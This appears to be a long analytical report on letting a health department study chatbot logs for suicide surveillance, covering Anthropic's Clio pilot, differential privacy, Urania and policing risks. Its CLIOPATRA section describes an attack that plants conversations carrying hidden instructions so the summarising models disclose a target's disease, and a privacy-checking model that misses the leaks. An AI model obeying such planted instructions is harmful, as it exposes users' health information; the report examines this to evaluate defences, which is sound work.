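Anthropic warned its partners that if a question requires Claude to find a problem in every conversation, Claude will find one, however small. This matters a great deal for request (b). If the department asked what the chatbot did wrong in each of 1,000 crisis conversations, the results could list close to 1,000 faults even if 950 of the replies were fine.

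The written descriptions add to this. Anthropic acknowledges that the system's instructions slightly favour groups that clearly describe harmful behaviour, and that Claude also tends to name a problem when asked about harm. Claude can describe a reply that agrees with the user as "uncritical sycophancy", and a correct answer without caveats as "overconfidence". A group's title often reflects its most worrying conversations more than its typical ones.

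Group sizes are also unreliable. Two runs on the same conversations will produce different groups, so a rise from 300 harmful replies to 400 might not reflect a real increase. Each conversation also goes into only one group, although roughly 10% of Claude.ai conversations cover several topics. The driver's conversation could be grouped under "plan a birthday party", and nobody reading the results would know that it contained a suicide plan.

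Anthropic recommends including an answer such as "nothing notable", or using a separate classifier to select conversations first. To measure how common something is, it recommends using fixed categories, and using the written groups only to show what those categories contain. The department could follow this advice by asking whether the chatbot offered a crisis line, whether it agreed with a delusion, and whether it discouraged the user from seeing a doctor, and by allowing "unclear" as an answer to each.

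Anyone using the grouped results would still need to know how often the system's answers were right. Its published accuracy figures come mainly from questions about the topic of a conversation, and Anthropic warns against citing them for judgements about Claude's behaviour or a user's emotions. Anthropic checked an earlier study of emotional conversations by hand, using only chats that users had opted in to share, for instance by submitting feedback. This avoids reading chats without permission, but probably few people send feedback about a conversation in which they planned suicide, and those who do are probably not typical of people who have such conversations.

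Grouped results can nevertheless describe a chatbot's behaviour in ways that referral counts can't. In that study, Anthropic found that Claude resisted the user's requests in fewer than 10% of coaching and counselling conversations, usually for safety reasons, for example by refusing to give dangerous weight-loss advice. A separate Anthropic study found that conversations that might undermine users' ability to make their own decisions were very rare but becoming more common. Users tended to like these conversations at the time, but to rate them poorly when they appeared to have acted on them.

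### The Imperial College London audit

Before publishing the pilot's results, Anthropic gave them to the AI Security and Privacy Lab at Imperial College London, which had two weeks to try to identify users. Anthropic also provided $1,000 in Claude credits and offered more. The company's written threat model, which sets out the attacks it wants to withstand, combines the European Data Protection Board's three tests with the motivated intruder. The company assumes that this intruder has the most capable AI models, everything on the public web and full knowledge of how the system works.

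The threat model sets no fixed minimum size for a safe group. Narrowing a group down to twenty real people would matter little if they all liked swimming, but much more if they had all asked how to end a relationship.

The Imperial team didn't identify any users or find any other breach of the threat model, but it did recognise a popular open-source software project because one group's description repeated distinctive phrases from the project's own text. Anthropic doesn't count this as a privacy harm, since many unrelated people used the software. It still plans to raise the minimum group size substantially, make descriptions less likely to repeat distinctive phrases, and run its own tests of future releases using the same technique.

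This is good evidence that a capable outsider would struggle to identify people from these particular results. But none of the three studies was about crises, and METR's was about programming. The audit also didn't test an attack in which someone adds their own conversations before the system runs.

### CLIOPATRA

*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) tested that kind of attack on a local copy of the system, not the real one. Each test combined 1,000 WildChat conversations, one invented medical conversation belonging to the target, and conversations planted by the attacker. The attacker knew the target's age, gender and one symptom, and tried to find out which of 47 diseases the target had.

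The planted conversations resemble what the target probably wrote, so the system tends to group them with the target's conversation. They also contain hidden instructions that push the models to include the disease in the group's description. The minimum group size doesn't protect the target, because the attacker plants one conversation fewer than the minimum, such as 49 when the minimum is 50. If the group appears in the results, it must include someone else's conversation, probably the target's.

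The researchers ran the copy with four families of models and looked for the disease in the results with a simple text search. If the search found nothing, the attacker could either guess from the symptom or decline to answer:

| Models running the system | Correct, including guesses | Targets for whom the search gave an answer | Those answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 34% | 17% | 100% |
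| Gemma (Google) | 37% | 19% | 100% |
| LLaMA (Meta) | 37% | 20% | 100% |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 71% | 65% | 98% |

An attacker who guessed without seeing the system's results was right 22% of the time. When the attacker used a language model instead of a text search to read the results, success including guesses rose to 39% with Claude and 81% with Qwen. Without guesses, success was 17% with Claude and 65% with Qwen, which matches the "up to 65%" in the paper's abstract. Even 17% is serious, because the attacker could tell which answers to trust.

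The attack became much less effective as the number of conversations grew. In a further test where the attacker knew five of the target's symptoms, the attack with the Claude models revealed the disease of 26% of targets among 1,000 conversations, 8% among 10,000 and 2% among 100,000. All of the answers were correct. The pilot's samples were two and a half times the size of the largest test, so the share could be even lower, but nobody has measured it.

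When the researchers ran the final privacy check on 163 group descriptions that had revealed a disease, it flagged none of them and gave more than half the best possible score. The model's stated reasons were that the descriptions contained no names or places, and that age, gender and symptoms were too general to identify anyone. However, those details were enough to identify someone when combined.

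### Could someone really plant the conversations?

Anthropic considered this kind of attack and judged it possible, but far too difficult to be worth the reward. It publishes the dates of a study only afterwards, so an attacker wouldn't know when to plant conversations or what question to prepare for. The planted conversations would also have to be picked in a random sample from a very large number of conversations, form a tight enough group, and get past both the automated check and the staff who read the results.

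Annamalai and colleagues reply that the pilot makes an attack more likely, because the outside researchers and their acquaintances may know a study's design in advance and anyone can now read the published results. They accept that an attacker might need to insert millions of conversations, but cite Anthropic's reports of malicious users operating on a large scale. They also argue that an audit is most informative when it assumes a stronger attacker than seems practical. When they reported the problem, Anthropic acknowledged the overall risk and said it was exploring defences, including better filtering and restricted access.

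One of the three, Peter Kairouz of Google Research, also co-wrote Urania, a rival system with a differential privacy guarantee. Urania resisted the attack better in the paper's own tests, so he has some interest in the result. Anthropic also has an interest in its system, and it chose the auditors and defined what they would count as a breach.

For the pilot, I think Anthropic has the better case. In the experiments, the target's conversation was always in the data. If a real study sampled one conversation in a thousand, the attacker would have to plant about 49,000 conversations to get 49 into the sample, and a target with a single relevant conversation would be missing from it 999 times out of 1,000. Ted, a privacy consultant, accepts in the blog post *Research highlight* that sampling probably reduces the risk and that Clio may not need differential privacy in practice. But Ted objects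 that Anthropic presented the design itself as protective, although privacy researchers have known for decades that k-anonymity is vulnerable to people who add their own data.

A weekly service for a health department would lose most of the protections that Anthropic relies on. The question would be public and the same every week, so an attacker would know what to plant and when. Counting suicidal users in small counties would also require including nearly every user rather than a small sample. A table of counts has no written descriptions that could reveal a user's disease, but fake users could still push a county over the minimum for publication. If the minimum were ten and someone ran nine fake accounts in a county, a published count would reveal that at least one real user there was planning suicide, and if the county had few users, the driver's ex-husband might feel sure who it was.

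### Secure research rooms

A secure research room lets approved people read the text, but the text still doesn't leave. The US Census Bureau runs research data centres this way with universities and other partners. Researchers apply with a specific project, work on confidential records inside a controlled system, and can take results away only after staff have checked them. Anyone who unlawfully discloses the records can face prison.

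Anthropic already gives some of its own staff similar access. Tamkin and colleagues report that a small number of authorised employees can read conversations flagged for breaking the usage policy in a secure environment. For safety work, the company also turns off the minimum group size and can trace results back to individual accounts. A room for health reviewers would extend this kind of access to people outside the company.

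Such a room would stop reviewers from copying conversations, but they could still recognise a user. The driver's neighbour might work for the health department, so the company would need reviewers from another state, or at least a rule that reviewers set aside any case they recognise. It would also have to decide whether to tell users that outsiders might read their conversations. With mediated access, the company can truthfully promise that no outside researcher will read them. In a room, the driver's privacy would depend on the reviewers' discretion and the penalties for disclosure.

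### What the health department could get

Mediated access suits request (a) better, and speed isn't the main obstacle. In its June 2026 Economic Index report, Anthropic (2026) used continuous sampling to track Claude use by day and hour. Tax-related conversations were eight times as common on 14 April, just before the American filing deadline, as on an average day in May. Medical questions and emotional support made up a larger share of use at weekends. Once a company has agreed on a yes-or-no question and tested it, it could count the answers every night.

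Small numbers are a much bigger obstacle. If 0.15% of conversations contained explicit suicidal planning, a sample the size of the pilot's would include about 375 such conversations worldwide. A state with 2% of the users would have seven or eight. The company would have to count all its users in the state and sort them by county. Anthropic's system had no geographic analysis in 2024, though the June report separates the United States from other countries.

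Even with a full count, a county would need about 33,000 users to reach a minimum of 50 people with explicit plans, at OpenAI's rate of 0.15% of weekly users. Many rural counties have fewer residents than that. The department could combine counties or use monthly totals, but it would then be slower to notice a cluster in one town.

Request (b) is harder to meet with grouped results. They could show that a chatbot often failed in the same way, which would be enough to ask the company for a fix, but not the exact words that persuaded one person to stop taking a drug. Someone has to read the conversation to find those words, and only the secure room allows that.

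The department could ask for grouped results first and then read a few conversations of each kind in the room. It would still see only the cases that the company's classifiers had caught, unless it also had a random sample of the rest. It would also have to rely on software to find the replies that mattered, because at ten seconds a message, a reviewer would need 750 hours to read the 270,000 messages in Bowen Wan's case.

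## Differential privacy and what it costs in small places

The trick with nine fake accounts works only because the published count is exact. If the company added a small random number to every county's count, a reader who saw "10" couldn't tell whether the true figure was 9, 10 or 13. Differential privacy is a method for choosing that random number. It lets the company prove a limit on how much a release can reveal about any one person, even to someone who has planted fake users or already knows about everyone else in the county. The random numbers make the counts less accurate, especially in small counties, where they are larger relative to the true count.

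### The definition

Take two sets of records, D and D′, which are identical except that D includes the school bus driver and D′ doesn't. Let M be the program that turns the records into a published result, using some randomness. M is differentially private if, for every set S of possible results:

Pr[M(D) is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) is in S]

The same must hold with D and D′ swapped, and for any other person in place of the driver. So adding or removing one person can't make any result more than e^ε times as likely. The company chooses ε (epsilon), also called the privacy budget. If ε is 0.1, e^ε is about 1.1, so the results hardly depend on the driver. If ε is 1, e^ε is about 2.7, and if ε is 10, e^ε is about 22,000.

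The definition also limits what a suspicious reader can learn. Suppose the driver's ex-husband thinks there is a 10% chance that she is in the count, which is odds of 1 to 9. The release can multiply those odds by at most e^ε. With an ε of 1, his suspicion can rise to 23% at most. With an ε of 7, it could rise above 99%, as Ted calculates in *What's up with all these large privacy budgets?*

Many systems use a looser version of the definition, which adds a second number, δ (delta), to the right-hand side. Roughly, δ is the chance that the limit set by ε fails. Designers keep it very small, for example 1 in 100,000.

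### Adding the noise

The simplest way to meet the definition for a count is the Laplace mechanism. The company works out the sensitivity, which is the most that one person can change the results. For a single count of users, the sensitivity is 1. The company then adds random noise with this scale:

b = sensitivity ÷ ε

The probability of noise x, positive or negative, is proportional to e^(−|x|/b), so large errors are rare. The standard deviation is about 1.4 times b.

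Suppose ε is 1 and the company publishes a count of 25. If the driver is in the data and the true count is 23, the noise was 2. If the driver isn't in the data, the true count is 22 and the noise was 3. Noise of 2 is about 2.7 times as likely as noise of 3, which is the limit the definition sets.

Noise protects people less with each question the company answers about them. Someone who asked the same question 100 times and averaged the answers would get close to the true count. Differential privacy accounts for this by adding up the epsilons, so two releases about the same people, each with an ε of 1, have a combined ε of at most 2. The epsilons for different counties' counts don't add up if each person can appear in only one county. Anything a reader calculates from a noisy result doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee, since the calculation doesn't use the original records.

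### One conversation or a whole year

The definition protects "one person" only if D and D′ differ by all of one person's data. A company can instead let them differ by one message, one conversation, or everything a user wrote in a day. This choice is called the unit of privacy. *Practitioners' Perspectives on a Differential Privacy Deployment Registry* (2025) points out that people often focus mostly on ε, although the unit also determines what the guarantee means.

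If a man writes to a chatbot about suicide every night, the company might publish results that protect each conversation separately with an ε of 1. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology would class this as event-level privacy. His seven conversations in a week could have a combined ε of 7, enough to turn a 10% suspicion into near certainty. Over a year, the total could reach 365, which in practice puts no limit on what the results could reveal about him. The guarantee would hide whether he wrote on a particular night, but his sister could still learn from the results that he is suicidal.

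Protecting each conversation separately works well for people who mention suicide once, but it gives the weakest protection to those who come back every night, who may also need it most.

### The county counts

For request (a), suppose the company counts each user at most once a week, in one county, and publishes the counts for 52 weeks. It wants the guarantee to cover the user's whole year. One person could change 52 counts by 1 each, so the sensitivity is 52:

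noise scale = 52 ÷ ε for the year

With a yearly ε of 10, the noise has a scale of 5.2 and a standard deviation of about 7.4. Lowering the yearly ε to 1 raises these to 52 and about 74.

The number of cases also varies by chance. If a county normally has N cases a week, the standard deviation from chance alone is about √N. To stand out by three standard deviations, the threshold that the C2 rule uses, a rise must reach:

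3 × √(N + 2b²) ÷ N

At OpenAI's rate of 0.15%, a county with 100,000 users would have 150 cases in a normal week, and one with 5,000 users would have 7.5. The smallest rises that would stand out are:

| Users in the county | Normal weekly cases | No added noise | Yearly ε of 10 | Yearly ε of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 150 | 25% | 29% | 149% |
| 5,000 | 7.5 | 110% | 314% | 2,944% |

In the large county, the noise added at an ε of 10 barely affects the department's ability to detect a rise. In the small one, the number of people planning suicide would have to go from 7 or 8 to about 31 before anyone could be reasonably sure that it had risen. Even without the noise, it would have to more than double to stand out from chance. Real thresholds would be higher, because this calculation leaves out classifier errors and uncertainty about the normal level.

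*Impacts of Census Differential Privacy for Small-Area Disease Mapping* (2022) explains that the noise in the 2020 US census is proportionally larger for small counts. Epidemiologists use census population figures to calculate disease rates, so a health department that divided its chat counts by the population of a small area would have noise in both numbers.

If a yearly ε of 10 is split evenly across 52 weeks, a 10% suspicion about someone the company counts every week could rise to more than 99.9%. If the company counts the bus driver in only two weeks, her share of the privacy budget is 2/52 of 10, or about 0.38, and her ex-husband's suspicion could rise from 10% to 14% at most. A yearly ε of 10 could therefore be acceptable for her but much harder to defend for the man who writes every night.

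### Making small counties more visible

The company could reduce the noise in several ways without changing the yearly ε of 10. For the county with 5,000 users, the smallest visible rise would be roughly:

| What the company changes | Smallest visible rise |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 314% |
| Combines 20 such counties | 29% across the combined area |
| Publishes every four weeks | 58% to 132% |
| Uses a different kind of noise and tighter accounting | 181% |
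| Sends one yes-or-no alert instead of counts | 112% |

Combining counties gives the most precise figure but no longer shows the small county separately. If suicidal planning doubled there and stayed the same in the other 19 counties, the combined count would rise by only 5%, far too little to notice.

Publishing every four weeks means 13 releases a year instead of 52, which cuts the noise to a quarter. The smallest detectable rise then depends on how long people stay in crisis. If each week's cases are different people, the county's four-week count is 30 and a rise of 58% is detectable. If the same people are in crisis throughout, the count is only 7.5 and the rise must reach 132%. In either case, a cluster that began on the first day could go unnoticed for four weeks.

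The department could also keep the releases weekly and smooth them itself. *Privacy-Preserving Nonlinear Observer Design Using Contraction Analysis* (2015) applies further filtering to a noisy signal in an example about syndromic surveillance. Averaging four weekly counts would halve the threshold to 157% without weakening privacy, but only for a rise that lasted all four weeks.

Tighter accounting can reduce the noise without delaying releases. Adding up the epsilons assumes that every weekly release reveals as much as it possibly could, which is very unlikely over 52 weeks. With Gaussian noise and a δ of 1 in 100,000, the company can use a more exact calculation, in which the noise it needs grows with the square root of the number of releases. In the large county, this would lower the threshold at a yearly ε of 1 from 149% to about 59%.

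The calculations are easy to get wrong, though. In *A list of real-world uses of differential privacy*, Ted checked a project that shared data from smart electricity meters and found that its paper had used the wrong formula for ε, which gave 0.843 instead of 4.72.

A yes-or-no alert uses much less of the budget. Each week, the company would compare the county's count with a fixed threshold, adding noise to both, and tell the department only whether the count was higher. With a standard technique, the "no" answers use no extra budget, leaving nearly all of it for the first "yes". *Differentially Private Change-Point Detection* (2018) develops private methods for spotting a change in a stream of data, and gives the example of the CDC looking for an outbreak in hospital visits.

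One alert would use up the year's privacy budget. If the company divided the budget among five possible alerts, the smallest detectable rise would be about 167%, and a false alert would use up one of the five. The company would also have to assign each user to one county for the year. The department would get no numbers, so its analysts couldn't tell a small rise from a large one or check whether the threshold still made sense.

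*Federated Epidemic Surveillance* (2023) tests another arrangement, in which each organisation looks for a rise in its own data and shares only the strength of the evidence, not its counts. A department could combine evidence from several chatbot companies this way, which would help where no single company has enough users. But the evidence is calculated from exact counts, so it has no differential privacy guarantee unless the companies add noise. In a county that normally has no cases, very strong evidence of a rise could still expose somebody.

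### Epsilons in earlier health projects

Google released several datasets with differential privacy during the COVID-19 pandemic. *Google COVID-19 Community Mobility Reports* (Aktay, Bavadekar and colleagues, 2020) describes daily figures on visits to places such as shops, parks and workplaces, based on users who had turned on their location history. Google added noise even to figures whose true value was zero, because otherwise just publishing a figure for a small place could have revealed that someone had been there.

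The mobility reports had a total ε of 2.64 for each user's day. If the daily values are simply added, the total for someone who appeared every day for a year could reach about 960. The guarantee is reasonable for a single trip to the pharmacy but gives almost no assurance about a year of trips.

*Google COVID-19 Search Trends Symptoms Dataset* (Bavadekar, Dai and colleagues, 2020) reports that Google used an ε of 1.68 per user per day for searches about some 400 symptoms. Google counted at most three symptoms per user per day at each geographic level and discarded the rest. About 75% of users stayed within that limit anyway. Where the daily figures were too unreliable, Google published weekly ones.

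It also dropped any figure that had less than a 50% chance of being within 25% of the true value. Under that rule, with a yearly ε of 10, a company answering request (a) would leave out counties with fewer than about 15 cases a week. At OpenAI's rate, those are counties with fewer than about 10,000 users.

Google made a different trade-off in its data on vaccination searches, which had an ε of 2.19 and a δ of 1 in 100,000 for each user's activity in a day. It published nothing for postal codes in counties with fewer than 100,000 people, and used the privacy budget this freed to make the county-level figures there more accurate (Bavadekar, Boulanger and colleagues, 2021, *Google COVID-19 Vaccination Search Insights*).

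If the company protected a short period, as Google did, request (a) would become much easier. With one user's week as the unit and an ε of 1, a rise of about 123% would be visible in the county with 5,000 users, close to the 110% visible with no noise. But the combined ε for the man who writes every night would be 52 over the year. The choice of unit makes more difference than any of the technical improvements, so users would learn very little from an announced ε of 1 unless the company also named the unit.

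Public bodies have also accepted large values of ε when the unit is a whole record. Ted's list includes a synthetic dataset of births from Israel's Ministry of Health, with an ε of 9.98 for each birth of a single baby. It also has one on human trafficking from Microsoft and the International Organization for Migration, with an ε of 12 for each victim.

There is no agreed safe value of ε. Ted defends large values partly because the usual alternatives, such as k-anonymity, set no limit on privacy loss, and because real attacks on differentially private systems have tended to be much less successful than the theory allows. If someone did find a practical attack, the company could lower ε instead of redesigning the system. These are good reasons to prefer differential privacy to a minimum group size, but they don't show that the company should publish the county counts at all.

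Users also often can't find out how much privacy they have been promised. *Differential Privacy Configurations Comparative Analysis* (2025) found that epsilon values vary more widely in industry than in academic research and that companies disclose too little about their privacy settings.

### Exposure notifications

In the projects above, Google held the exact data and added the noise itself. Apple and Google built a system that avoided this for their exposure notifications, which warned people who had been near someone with COVID-19. According to *Exposure Notifications Private Analytics* (Geoghegan, 2022), health authorities wanted to know how well the warnings worked so that they could adjust the settings.

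Apple and Google's *Exposure Notification Privacy-preserving Analytics (ENPA)* (2021) explains how it worked for users who agreed to take part:

1. The phone turned its data into a list of yes-or-no answers, such as whether it had shown a certain number of warnings.
2. It flipped each answer with a probability of about 1 in 3,000, which corresponds to an ε of 8.
3. It split the result into two encrypted parts, neither of which meant anything alone, and sent one to the health authority's server and the other to an independent helper.
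4. Each server added up its parts from all the phones. The health authority combined the two sums to get the totals.

An ε of 8 gives weak protection by itself, because nearly every answer is true. Most of the protection came from mixing the answers together. With a million phones and a δ below 1 in a million, the ε for the totals was under 0.23. With 100,000 phones it was under 1.02, and with 10,000 the proven limit was still about 8. Small places therefore kept most of their accuracy but lost much of the privacy guarantee, the reverse of what happens in the county calculation.

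Ted notes that the white paper doesn't specify the unit of privacy or the minimum number of phones, so it is hard to know how well the system protected a person over several months.

### Urania

A noisy count can answer request (a), but request (b) asks what went wrong in the chats. Urania, a system from Google Research, tries to produce written descriptions of groups with a differential privacy guarantee. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *URANIA*, designed it as an alternative to Anthropic's system, which relies on a model to leave out private details. It works in four stages:

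1. As in Anthropic's system, a model summarises each conversation and software turns the summary into numbers. A private clustering method then chooses the centres of the groups, with enough noise that no single conversation can move a centre much. Each conversation joins the group with the nearest centre.
2. The system adds noise to the size of each group and drops any group whose noisy size is below a threshold.
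3. A model reads a sample of conversations from each remaining group and picks up to five keywords for each, from a fixed list of about 200. The system counts the keywords, adds noise to the counts, and keeps the most common ones.
4. A model writes a description of the group from those keywords alone. It never sees the conversations.

The last stage uses no privacy budget because it works only from results that are already private. It also blocks the hidden instructions that CLIOPATRA relied on, because the model that writes the description doesn't receive the text of the chats. A planted chat can at most add a few votes for words on the list.

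A list built from the private conversations could leak information, since it might include a rare surname. The researchers therefore tried building it from a public collection of chats, or from the private conversations using a noisy test that kept only words found in many of them.

Liu and colleagues ran Urania on a public collection of chatbot conversations and compared it with Simple-Clio, their own simplified, non-private imitation of Anthropic's system. They measured how many of Simple-Clio's topics also appeared in Urania's descriptions. Adding up the ε for each stage gives these totals:

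| Total ε | Simple-Clio's topics that Urania covered |
|---|---|
| No limit | 90.7% |
| 17 | 72.3% |
| 14 | 46.1% |
| 8 | 27.1% |
| 5 | 7.8% |

The number of groups fell from about 3,700 at the weakest private setting to about 300 at the strongest. Lowering ε from 17 to 14 removed only 11% of the descriptions but more than a third of the topics covered. The researchers suspect that the clustering systematically drops some types of conversation, though they couldn't tell which. This is a serious gap for a health department, because the missing conversations could include the harmful replies it asked about.

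Language models that compared the two systems' descriptions preferred Urania's 62% to 70% of the time, but when a model scored the descriptions separately, both systems averaged below 1.4 out of 5. In one example, a user asked whether the chatbot spoke Russian. Simple-Clio's description was about Russian language support, while Urania's was "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". The researchers suggest that human judges might notice this loss of detail more than the models did.

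In *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use*, Knop and Liu (2025) also tested whether someone could tell from the descriptions if one sensitive health conversation was among 100. The attack scored 0.53 against Urania and 0.58 against Simple-Clio, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They call this evidence that Urania provides significantly stronger protection. But with 200 runs, a difference of 0.05 could easily be chance, and the attack was so simple that it barely worked against either system. Urania's mathematical proof is a better argument for it than this test.

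That proof covers one conversation at a time. Liu and colleagues describe protecting all of a user's conversations as an open problem. Urania's size threshold counts conversations, whereas Anthropic's system also requires a minimum number of accounts. If the man who writes every night had several hundred similar chats, he could fill a group in Urania by himself, and its description would be about him. The description would contain only general words from the list, but "suicide", "insomnia" and "custody" might be enough for his sister to recognize him.

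### Artificial transcripts

Another way to answer request (b) is to give reviewers artificial transcripts, which a model writes to resemble the real ones as a group. Researchers have developed several ways to do this with differential privacy.

The main method is private fine-tuning. The company trains a language model on the real transcripts, but limits how much each one can affect each training step and adds noise. The model then writes new transcripts. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a practical guide, considers this the best method for quality if the company has enough data and computing power.

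Other methods avoid the resource-intensive training. *Differentially Private Synthetic Text Generation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)* (2025) describes two of them. In one, a model paraphrases real texts while the system limits how much those texts can influence the model's choice of each word. In the other, a model that has never seen the real texts writes many candidates, and the system uses differential privacy to select those closest in meaning to the real ones.

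A newer approach uses diffusion language models, which start with masked or scrambled text and refine all of it over several rounds, instead of writing one word after another. The company adds noise to the numbers that represent the meaning of its real texts, then uses the noisy numbers to steer the model. *Guided Diffusion for Trustworthy Synthetic Text Generation* (2026) reports that, on two datasets, this produced more faithful and useful text than private fine-tuning or the candidate-selection method, and ran much faster than candidate selection.

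The main problem with using these transcripts for request (b) would remain even if they were better written. If an artificial transcript shows the chatbot designing a schedule for coming off an epilepsy drug, the model may have written it because many real users got such schedules, or it may have made it up. A reviewer couldn't tell which, and couldn't ask OpenAI or anyone else to explain a reply that no chatbot ever gave. If only Bowen Wan got such a schedule, a system that protects her properly must behave almost as if her conversations weren't there.

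Artificial transcripts would be more useful for preparation. In the trial runs for Anthropic's pilot, artificial Claude conversations might have resembled the real chats more closely than WildChat did, and mistakes in them would have mattered less because the researchers would still have run the final questions on real chats. A company could also use artificial transcripts to train a classifier. According to Ted's list, Google has trained a safety classifier on private artificial data, though without reporting the ε.

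### Rare events

Differential privacy makes rare events hard to detect in every system described here. If only one person in a state received a particular harmful reply, publishing the reply would reveal that this person was in the data, so a differentially private system can't reliably publish it. A larger ε makes such events easier to detect but weakens the privacy protection.

This matters less for request (a), where the department is looking for a rise among many people. For request (b), reviewers would need another source, such as a secure research room or a complaint from the family, to learn about a fault that has killed one person so far.

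### The company still has the chats

Differential privacy usually limits what a release reveals without changing the original records. In *Differential Privacy for Statistics*, Dwork and Smith describe the setting that first motivated it, in which a "trusted and trustworthy curator", such as the Census Bureau, collects the data and publishes statistics. A chatbot company's employees could still read the driver's transcript, a court could order the company to hand it over, and a hacker could steal it.

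Google has tried to reduce the need for trust by processing data inside sealed hardware that even the computer's operator cannot look into. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that Google uses for Recorder, a transcription app on its Pixel phones. The phone encrypts a transcript and attaches a list of the programs that may process it. A language model inside the sealed hardware assigns the transcript a topic, and only noisy totals come out. Because the programs are public, outsiders can check what they do.

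An analyst can ask the model any question, even one designed to single out a user, because the noise would hide that user's answer. With this system, a company could answer a health department's new question without anyone reading a transcript or checking the results for names.

The unit of privacy also matters here. *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) gives a "user-level" ε of 1 for an example from Recorder. The technical paper says the system treats each phone upload as a separate unit, so the two descriptions match only if each user uploads once in the period. Cheu and colleagues planned to let customers choose other units, such as one user's week in one location, which is close to what request (a) needs.

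Sealed hardware can also leak information, because attackers can sometimes work out what is happening inside from clues such as timing or patterns of memory use. *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (Gascón and Raykova, 2026) reports that researchers keep finding new leaks of this kind. It describes an added layer of encryption that lets Google's servers add up the phones' data without decrypting any one phone's contribution. This encryption protects the adding-up step, but not the sorting of transcripts by topic, because a model has to read a transcript to sort it.

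Google's Recorder app creates transcripts on the user's phone, so Google can avoid ever seeing them. A chatbot company normally receives users' messages on its own servers to reply to them, and then keeps them. It could use sealed hardware to prove that its analysis for the health department was private, but it would still have the conversation logs.

### True conclusions about a group

The guarantee compares a release that includes the driver's data with one that doesn't, so it doesn't protect her from conclusions that would have been the same without her. Suppose the company correctly finds that night-shift workers in her part of the state are three times as likely as other users to describe a suicide plan. Removing her data would hardly change that result, so the company could publish it with a very small ε.

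Her employer could still read the finding and start asking drivers on the late routes about their mental health, or an insurer could raise its prices for the whole depot. A driver who had never used a chatbot would face the same questions. The health department could also use the finding to put a counsellor at the depot. Differential privacy cannot block the harmful uses while allowing this one.

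## How sharing can harm the people in the logs

Sharing chatbot logs could harm people in several ways, and a safeguard against one may not protect against another. For example, if an employer questions a driver about her mental health because of a statistic about late routes, she is harmed even though nobody has identified her chat.

| Harm | Example | Who could cause it | Who is most exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
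| Being named | The driver's ex-husband recognises her transcript and uses it in a custody dispute | Abusive partners, colleagues, police | People in suicidal crisis, abuse victims |
| Having a condition inferred | A life insurer works out from questions about lithium that an applicant has bipolar disorder | Insurers, employers | People with psychiatric diagnoses, people seeking abortions |
| Stigma as a member of a small group | A depot stops hiring for the late routes from one town | Employers, insurers, neighbours | People in small towns and small minorities |
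| Reuse for another purpose | Immigration officers search records collected for suicide prevention | Immigration officers, police, companies | Undocumented migrants, people seeking abortions |
| Falling silent | A teenager stops telling the chatbot about violence at home | Anyone who announces monitoring, even if no data ever leaks | Minors, people who confide in nobody else |

An abusive partner could recognise a transcript as easily as the driver's ex-husband could. Even a man who wrongly decides that a transcript is his wife's may hurt her.

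Chats also expose people who have never used a chatbot. A woman asking how to help her suicidal brother may give his name, his diagnosis and the drug he stopped taking. He never agreed to the chatbot's terms, he can't delete the chat, and software that removes her details could miss his.

Research can hurt a whole group, as it did the Havasupai Tribe, who live in the Grand Canyon. From 1990, members gave blood to Arizona State University researchers, understanding that it was for work on diabetes. Researchers also used the samples to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and the tribe's origins. In 2010, the university settled with 41 members for $700,000. Removing the donors' names could not have prevented the offence, because the findings about inbreeding and origins concerned the tribe as a whole. A health department could cause the same kind of harm by publishing suicide figures for a town,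 a trade or a religious minority, even if the data were anonymous.

### Police, immigration officers and Tumbler Ridge

Police can get private messages with a warrant. In Nebraska in 2022, officers investigating the burial of a fetus obtained Facebook messages in which a mother and her 17-year-old daughter discussed abortion pills. Both later pleaded guilty, and a court sentenced the mother to two years in prison and the daughter to 90 days in jail. Police could already seek similar conversations from chatbot companies, and sharing identifiable records with a health department would let police seek them there too.

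Government agencies also pass health data to one another. In June 2025 the Associated Press reported that the federal agency in charge of Medicaid, the health insurance programme for people on low incomes, had given immigration authorities personal data on millions of enrollees. Twenty states sued over the transfer. Undocumented migrants who hear about this have good reason to distrust a promise that a health department will use chats only to prevent suicide.

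US and Canadian law also allows a company to disclose personal information to officials in an emergency but doesn't require it to, according to *Closing the Reporting Gap* (2026). A mass shooting in February 2026 drew attention to how OpenAI uses this freedom. Police allege that an 18-year-old killed eight people and injured about 25 in the remote town of Tumbler Ridge in western Canada before killing herself. OpenAI had flagged and banned her ChatGPT account about eight months earlier without telling the police, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

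*Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a web page by the law firm Edelson, summarises Wall Street Journal reporting that about a dozen employees had reviewed the account and some wanted to contact the police. OpenAI had decided that the account did not meet its policy's threshold of "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others".

On 26 February O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that the company had made its criteria for referring users more flexible in the preceding months. OpenAI can now refer users even if they haven't discussed the target, means and timing of an attack, and mental health and behavioural experts help it assess difficult cases. Under these rules it would have referred the suspect's account. OpenAI also promised direct contacts with Canadian police, regular reviews of the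 thresholds in its detection software, and better detection of banned users who return, as the suspect had done with a second account.

The changes in the letter concern violence against other people. OpenAI wrote in August 2025 that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police because conversations with ChatGPT are so private. The following month its chief executive, Sam Altman, described an exception for users under 18. If a user that age was having suicidal thoughts, the company would try to reach the parents, and if it couldn't, it would contact the authorities in cases of imminent harm. This could save a child's life, but it is a poor arrangement for a child who is in danger from a parent.

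Looser criteria for reporting users to police should catch more real threats. But officers will also visit more people who were venting or writing fiction, since false flags easily outnumber true ones when real cases are so rare. A police visit can itself be dangerous for someone in crisis. By the Washington Post's count, about one in five of the people American police have shot dead since 2015 had signs of mental illness.

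Police can't use the county counts in request (a) to visit a user's home. But users who have heard about police referrals may not know that counts are different, and may stop writing to the chatbot because of either.

### Share links in Google

Some users have exposed their own chats by accident. In July 2025 Fast Company found nearly 4,500 ChatGPT conversations in Google's search results, some of them about mental health. The users had created a link to the chat, perhaps to send to a friend, and had ticked a box to make the chat "discoverable". Smaller text explained that it could then appear in web searches.

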